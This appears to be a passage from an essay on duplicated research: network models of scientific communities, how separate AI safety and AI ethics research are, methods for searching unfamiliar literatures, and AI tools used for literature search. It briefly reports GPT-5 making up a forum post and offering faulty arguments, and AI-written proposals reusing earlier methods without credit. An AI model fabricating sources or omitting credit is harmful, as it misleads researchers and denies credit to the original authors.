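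Zollman set up the model so that the new option was better, then ran it 10,000 times for each network. Researchers in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbors, reached the right answer more often than researchers who all heard from each other. In the ring, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few people, and the others keep testing. But good results also spread slowly, so researchers in the ring took much longer to agree.

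He then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was having a low share of the possible links. It also helped if a person's neighbours were not linked to each other. Two close-knit communities have a low share of the possible links overall, but within each community most neighbours are linked. Unlucky results may not spread from one community to the other, but they can spread quickly within either.

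### How narrow the effect is

Zollman's new option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the old one. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, so the new option produced one more success on average, while chance typically shifts the total by about 16. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tried other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, running at least 10,000 simulations for each.

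With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always reached the right answer and the fully connected network did so 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected network.

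Hearing less from one another therefore helps researchers only when the problem is hard because the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, or each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding data is an odd response to having too little of it. A community could instead demand more evidence before it drops an option, or keep some stubborn members who continue testing unpopular ones. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that ways of keeping scientists on different theories can delay agreement on a good one.

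Rosenstock's team never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's original model, and they cite two experiments with human participants that found some evidence of a similar effect. But in other models, including one in which biased members try to sway the rest, more communication is better.

Some questions in AI safety are easy enough to answer with one careful test. When researchers finally compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting a concept, the gap was large enough for one such test to reveal, so isolation could only have delayed the discovery. Whether a whole research programme will pay off in ten years is a much harder question, because the evidence is slow to arrive and noisy. For questions like that, some protection from other people's early disappointments could be worth the delay.

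### Different bets and the same bet twice

Suppose the ten researchers in Kitcher's example belong to two communities of five. If each community takes a different method, the chance of success is 62.1 per cent. If both work on the first method and share out the tasks, it is 47.5 per cent. If both work on the first method and unknowingly take the same steps, it is 38.8 per cent, the same as for one community working alone. Separation is therefore useful when it leads the communities to try different methods, but not when they repeat each other's work.

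The weak-to-strong experiment took a different approach from earlier work. But a newcomer to language models who learns from their own mistakes that probes need controls is repeating old work. The groups that trained sparse autoencoders in 2023 also took the same approach as one another, but they were in touch, so they could at least compare results and avoid some repetition.

Kitcher's and Zollman's models also require different kinds of separation. In Kitcher's model, prize-seeking scientists spread out across methods because they know how many others are working on each one. In Zollman's model, the benefit comes from not hearing about discouraging early results. A community can get both benefits if it keeps track of what its neighbours are trying but doesn't let their early failures stop it from finishing tests of its own approach. It gets neither benefit from being unaware of well-tested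 results that were published five years earlier.

### How separate are the communities?

The largest study of separation concerns a different pair of communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. To measure collaboration between the two communities, they mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

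Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. These percentages are consistent only if the calculation used two groups. In that case, there were about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the groups, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83 per cent, stayed within a group. Yet 51 per cent of the authors had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller must have left them out or assigned each to one group.

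The method also creates some of the similarity it finds, because it labels authors by the keywords in their papers, and two people who write a paper together both get that paper's score. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the communities, but this was still 52.9 per cent after the researchers shuffled the labels, so the network's reliance on a few people is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. A better sign is that only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

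None of this measures who reads whom. Roytburg and Miller say they studied joint authorship, not the influence that citations capture, although *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes their paper as a study of citation patterns. The safety papers in their sample all come from conferences, so the sample leaves out the forum posts at the centre of Casper's complaint.

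In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) studied the breadth of safety research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. They sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the second largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward, and included the papers on existential risk.

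The reviewers conclude that safety research is much broader than the concern with human extinction that many people associate with it. They reach this conclusion partly because they searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and much ordinary machine learning aims at robustness. They count Adebayo's test of saliency maps, for example, as safety research. The review therefore shows that safety and machine learning share many topics, but it doesn't show that the two communities know each other's work.

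The mix of topics has changed since then. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area and perhaps one of the community's more unusual bets, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent of published papers, though its researchers may still be posting on forums.

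Institutions within AI safety seem fairly well connected. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped joint authorship across 200 papers and found 95.6 per cent of institutions in a single connected group. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than leading universities, which suggests that the companies collaborate less with outsiders.

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of citations between the AI safety community and mainstream machine learning. The closest attempt is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It groups papers by their citation links and looks for clusters with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This can show where those topics sit within machine learning, but because it classifies papers by subject, it doesn't distinguish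 between communities that work on the same subject, which are what the dispute is about.

Counting citations directly would require classifying authors by community, including forum posts, and adjusting for how much each community has written. Suppose safety researchers wrote 10 per cent of the papers on a topic and gave half of their citations to each other. They would then cite the average paper from their own community nine times as often as the average paper from outside it. If they had written half of the papers, the same share of citations would show no preference.

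## How should a researcher search an unfamiliar literature?

Researchers who want to know what a neighbouring community has already done usually begin by searching for an idea by the name they use for it. This works badly when the other community uses a different name. Cunningham's team, for example, searched for sparse coding and missed several papers on training networks to be sparse from the start.

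Mathematics has the clearest cases, because a mathematician can prove that two differently worded statements match. In 1961 Paul Erdős asked whether every function in a large class has a path along which a certain integral stays finite. A 1984 paper answers the question by proving a more general result about "subharmonic" functions, but it mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A public website still listed the problem as open in 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of scientists' reports on working with OpenAI's model.

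They also give cases where vocabulary was only part of the difficulty. As a student, Sawhney spent some time on a problem that somebody had already solved in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that could describe hundreds of papers. Another solution was a brief remark between two theorems. A published review of that paper overlooked the remark, and most of the proof was in an earlier article in German.

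### Joining two literatures

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson published "Undiscovered public knowledge". The title refers to knowledge that is in print but nobody has put together, because the pieces belong to fields whose researchers don't read each other's work. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists several forms of it, including a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two published premises and a hidden refutation, where the evidence against a hypothesis is somewhere its supporters never look. A researcher about to build on an idea has most to gain from finding a hidden refutation.

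Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow painfully in the cold. *EpiphaNet* describes a few papers on Raynaud's that reported unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells in patients. Other papers, which never mentioned Raynaud's, reported that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelet clumping was also high in the patients and that fish oil reduced it. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, though he was not a physician and ran no experiment. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

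The two literatures had no articles in common, but they shared intermediate terms such as "blood viscosity". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how to find such terms by searching the titles of papers on each topic and listing the terms that appear in both.

The recipe is harder to follow than it sounds, because medical topics share many terms. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked topics by the number of links they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had connected with migraine in the same way, came 166th. A more sophisticated statistical score ranked both even lower. Finding a link among a thousand candidates is much harder than checking one already suspected. Swanson never had to pick fish oil out of such a list because, by the same paper's account, he didn't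 start with only the disease.

The most useful intermediate term for a machine learning method is usually mathematical, because two fields may share no jargon and still have methods that maximise the same quantity under the same constraint.

### How long to search

Let q be the chance that relevant prior work exists, d the chance that a search finds it, v the share of the project's effort that finding it would save, and C the project's cost. A search pays for itself on average as long as it costs less than

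q × d × v × C.

With q = 0.3, d = 0.5, v = 0.5 and C = 400 hours, the search finds something 15 per cent of the time and each success saves 200 hours, so the limit is 30 hours.

The best time to stop is usually before the break-even point of thirty hours, because d rises quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose the first five hours of searching give a 30 per cent chance of finding the prior work, the next five raise it to 45 per cent and another five raise it to 50. The expected savings from the three blocks are 18, 9 and 3 hours. The last block takes five hours to save an expected three, so the researcher should stop after ten hours.

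All the inputs except C are guesses, and even C is usually an underestimate. Nobody has measured q for AI safety, and duplication rates from other sciences are a poor guide to it, so trying a range of values helps more than arguing over one. If q is 0.1 the limit is 10 hours, and if q is 0.6 it is 60, so a day of searching is worthwhile on either guess. For an experiment that takes ten hours, the original figures allow only 45 minutes, so it may be best to take a quick look and then run the experiment. The formula recommends somewhat too little searching because it counts only the searcher's own time, not the harm that missed prior work does to earlier authors and later readers.

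A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that there is anything to find, from q to

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

In the example, q falls from 30 to about 18 per cent. A more thorough search, with d = 0.8, would have brought it down to 8 per cent. Repeating the same search after that is seldom worthwhile, but a new search makes sense if the researcher has learned another name for the idea, or if early experiments have turned it into a different idea. The researcher should also search again before any stage that will take a lot of time or money, and before submitting the paper. A search just before submission saves little effort, but it can still prevent a false claim of novelty.

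### A procedure, tried on quantilizers

1. Restate the idea without its jargon, as inputs, outputs and an objective.
2. List fields that face the same formal problem, whatever they use it for.
3. Find a survey or textbook chapter in each promising field and learn its words for the idea.
4. Follow citations from the best papers in both directions, back through their reference lists and forward to later papers that cite them.
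5. Show the restatement to a specialist, and ask what they call it and what tends to go wrong.
6. Write down what matches and what differs.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit, proposed the quantilizer in 2016. She worried that an AI that always takes the action with the highest estimated value might choose an extreme action whose harms the estimate leaves out. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how often people take each action. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction t, in proportion to the base probabilities.

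With ten equally common actions and t = 0.2, a quantilizer chooses at random between the best two. Each then has a probability of 50 per cent instead of 10, a fivefold increase. In general, no action becomes more than 1/t times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. So if ordinary behaviour causes one unit of unnoticed harm on average, and harm is never negative, this quantilizer causes at most five on average. A system that maximises has no such limit, because it may pick the most harmful of a million equally common actions every time.

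A search for "quantilizer" leads straight back to AI safety, because Taylor coined the word. The plain restatement goes further. The inputs are a probability P(a) and an estimated value U(a) for each action a. The output is a new set of probabilities Q(a), and the objective is to

maximise Σ Q(a)U(a), subject to Q(a) ≤ P(a)/t for every action.

Several fields select the best fraction of something. Animal breeders keep the top few per cent of a herd as parents, and the cross-entropy method in optimisation fits its next round of guesses to the best of the last round. But finance uses the same mathematics as the quantilizer. Risk managers use expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction t of cases. By a standard theorem, found in any textbook on risk measures, this equals the highest average loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes so that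 none becomes more than 1/t times as likely. Replacing "loss" with "estimated value" gives the quantilizer's problem.

The fourth step is to follow a paper's references back and its citations forward, which Wohlin (2014) calls snowballing in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*. He tested his guidelines by repeating a published review in software engineering. A good start here is a 2000 paper by Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev on optimising conditional value at risk. Its references lead back to Philippe Artzner and colleagues, who set out the conditions a sensible risk measure should meet. Later citations lead to reinforcement learning, where Yinlam Chow and colleagues showed in 2015 that optimising conditional value at risk also protects against errors in a model of the environment.

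Snowballing can't take a searcher from one literature to another if the two don't cite each other. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, describes Swanson's literatures as "bibliographically noninteractive" in this sense. The searcher needs a starting paper in each literature, which is why the restatement and the list of fields have to come first.

A specialist in risk would probably warn about problems with estimation. If t is 1 per cent and the system considers 1,000 sampled actions, only ten are in the top group. If the estimates contain random errors, that group will also include a disproportionate number of overestimated actions, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Someone who knows only the safety literature might have to discover this by experiment.

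| Quantilizer | Expected shortfall | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution over actions | Probabilities of outcomes | Same role |
| Best fraction t | Worst fraction t | Same, with the sign reversed |
| No action more than 1/t times as likely | Limit on reweighting in the theorem | Same inequality |
| Rule for choosing an action | Measurement of a portfolio's risk | Different purpose |
| Limit on harms that the estimate omits | Losses that the model includes | Different guarantee |

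The optimisation problem is therefore old, and a paper on quantilizers can cite the theorem. Taylor's remaining contributions are the proposals to act on the reweighted probabilities and to use the limit as protection against harms that nobody has listed. We can't tell from this whether Taylor knew the finance literature.

### What AI tools can find

Language models help most with listing the right fields, which is hard for people who know only their own. In August 2025, the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 an unpublished theorem and asked for similar results in other areas. He and his colleagues had proved that certain sets of points always have a small group of representatives. For every point in the set, some representative is at least 1/32 as large in every coordinate. They had needed the result for a problem in statistics and weren't sure where else it applied.

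After eight minutes, GPT-5 replied that Zhivotovskiy's representatives were essentially "approximate Pareto sets", which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis had studied in 2000. These sets are used in optimisation with several goals. Someone comparing delivery routes by cost and speed, for example, may want a short list where, for any route left off, some listed route is at most slightly worse on both measures. Zhivotovskiy writes that the reference could at first be mistaken for a hallucination. But when he worked through the older proof, he found that it did construct the same kind of representatives, and the connection led his group to extend their theorem.

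GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on his website, became much better known mainly because an OpenAI executive misdescribed it. On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, next reported results on ten problems "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

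Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. The claim was wrong, but the search results were good and are more relevant to rediscovery than ten new proofs would have been.

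Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to look for a published solution to every problem listed as open. Each prompt contained a link to the problem or a picture of it, and an instruction to search even though the problem was listed as open. GPT-5 found solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. They saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. For the 1961 question, it also helped them check that the 1984 paper's definition of "subharmonic" was broad enough. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly through literature search.

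These results don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 685 problems still listed as open at the end of October 2025 had published solutions that GPT-5 missed. A newer benchmark built on the list doesn't provide one either, because it tests proof rather than literature search. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to settle them in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems.

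Measuring a search tool's accuracy requires knowing the right answers in advance. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new research proposals, so they knew the source of each one. They then tested whether AI tools could recognise each proposal as a copy.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
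| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had both texts, so the main difficulty was finding the original. (GPT-4o's advantage when given only the proposal probably comes from having written the disguises.) On a sample of 36 proposals, OpenScholar (a research tool with a database of 45 million papers) and the plagiarism checker Turnitin both scored zero.

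These scores are for models from 2024, and the Erdős searches suggest that GPT-5 was already much better. But the tasks also differ. A mathematical problem is stated exactly, so a searcher can tell whether a paper solves it. Most ideas in AI safety are vaguer, and a tool that looks for resemblances will always find some. The researcher should give the tool the plain restatement, ask for the closest earlier work in each of several fields, and then read the papers.

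Failed searches are worth recording too. Bloom, Terence Tao and others now post a note on the Erdős Problems website when AI tools can't find a solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call this a "soft certificate" that the literature probably doesn't contain a solution. The strength of this evidence depends on d, the probability that a search finds relevant work if it exists, which is fairly high for a well-defined theorem and lower for a loosely defined concept.

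### Ideas that arrive without their source

A language model trained on much of the literature can also repeat an idea without citing its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, two computer scientists, asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. It first gave several faulty arguments and made up a forum post in which one of them supposedly asked the same question. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

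A new query to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper. The two researchers already knew the paper existed when they made the query, but their wording didn't hint at it, so asking the same question earlier might have spared them the disappointment. Anyone who gets an idea from an AI tool should start a new session, describe the idea and ask who has published it. The match with Alon's result also doesn't confirm it, because the chance of copying is high when a model may have read the original.

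Gupta and Pruthi looked for the same problem in AI-written research. They gave 13 experts 50 documents: 36 new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 examples that other researchers had already showcased. The experts searched for earlier work that used the same method and scored the overlap from 1 to 5. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to confirm the high scores. Twelve documents, or 24 per cent, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, meaning that most of the method came from one to three earlier papers without credit. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36 per cent.

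One proposal's "resonance graph" was what an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the other parts of the method matched too. Reviewers in a previous study had missed the match, probably because they were judging novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source. The proposals had also passed an automatic check for similar papers, which rejected only about 1 per cent of candidates.

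The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI models borrow more than people do. Experts told to look for plagiarism may also find it too readily, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. Overlap alone also doesn't show whether an idea was copied or rediscovered. Either way, someone who carries out such a proposal has a duty to cite the earlier paper.

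A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude agents had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched genetic data for 21 hours and picked out a repeating DNA pattern near a known enzyme. The pattern was in the genetic code of viruses, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an unusual repeat of this kind.

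Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on such systems at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the team's research to 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also been sharing its work with Claude. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic denies this, but he has stopped using Claude.

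The conversations show only that contact was possible. Two groups looking for odd repeats in genetic data could well find the same one independently. Outsiders can't settle whether contact happened, because Anthropic holds the records of training data and of who had access to what. A better literature search wouldn't have prevented the dispute, since the Copenhagen results were unpublished, but asking specialists in the field might have.

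### Reading too early and finding out too late

Some researchers object that reading first narrows their thinking, and there is evidence for this. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith reported that engineers who saw an example before designing something tended to reuse the example's features, even ones their instructions ruled out. A newcomer who starts with a survey may likewise learn which questions the field considers sensible and stop asking the others, and some of the benefits of separate communities would be lost.

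This is a good reason to think about a problem before reading, but not to start running experiments. Working out an idea and writing it down takes only a few days, whereas the experiments may take months. The researcher can work alone at first, save a dated note of the idea and the result they expect, and then search the literature before starting the experiments. The note will also be evidence that they reached the idea independently. In a team, one member can read while another attempts the problem without hearing what the first has found.

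In his contribution to the GPT-5 collection, the mathematician Timothy Gowers compares AI tools to calculators, which people use better if they can do the arithmetic themselves. He is comfortable asking for help with something he could probably do himself given time, but less comfortable handing over a hard problem and hoping for the answer. By that standard, a literature search is easy to delegate, since the researcher can check the result by reading the paper.

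If earlier work turns up only when the project is nearly finished, the researcher should cite it where the paper first introduces the idea, map the old terms to the new ones in a short table or paragraph, and state what is still new. Zhivotovskiy's account is a good model for the last step. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had already shown that small sets of representatives exist, but the size of their sets grows with the range of the values. His group's theorem removes that dependence when the original set is convex (has no dents or holes).

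Less of the work may be new than the researcher hoped. Guruswami and Gopalan could claim only their proof of the second half of the answer, which differs from Alon's. If nothing is new, the work may still be worth publishing, as long as it is labeled a replication. If the paper is already public, the researcher should cite the earlier work and give the date the citation was added, so that readers don't think the researcher knew of it when writing the paper. The abstract should also include the older term, so that a keyword search for either term finds the paper.
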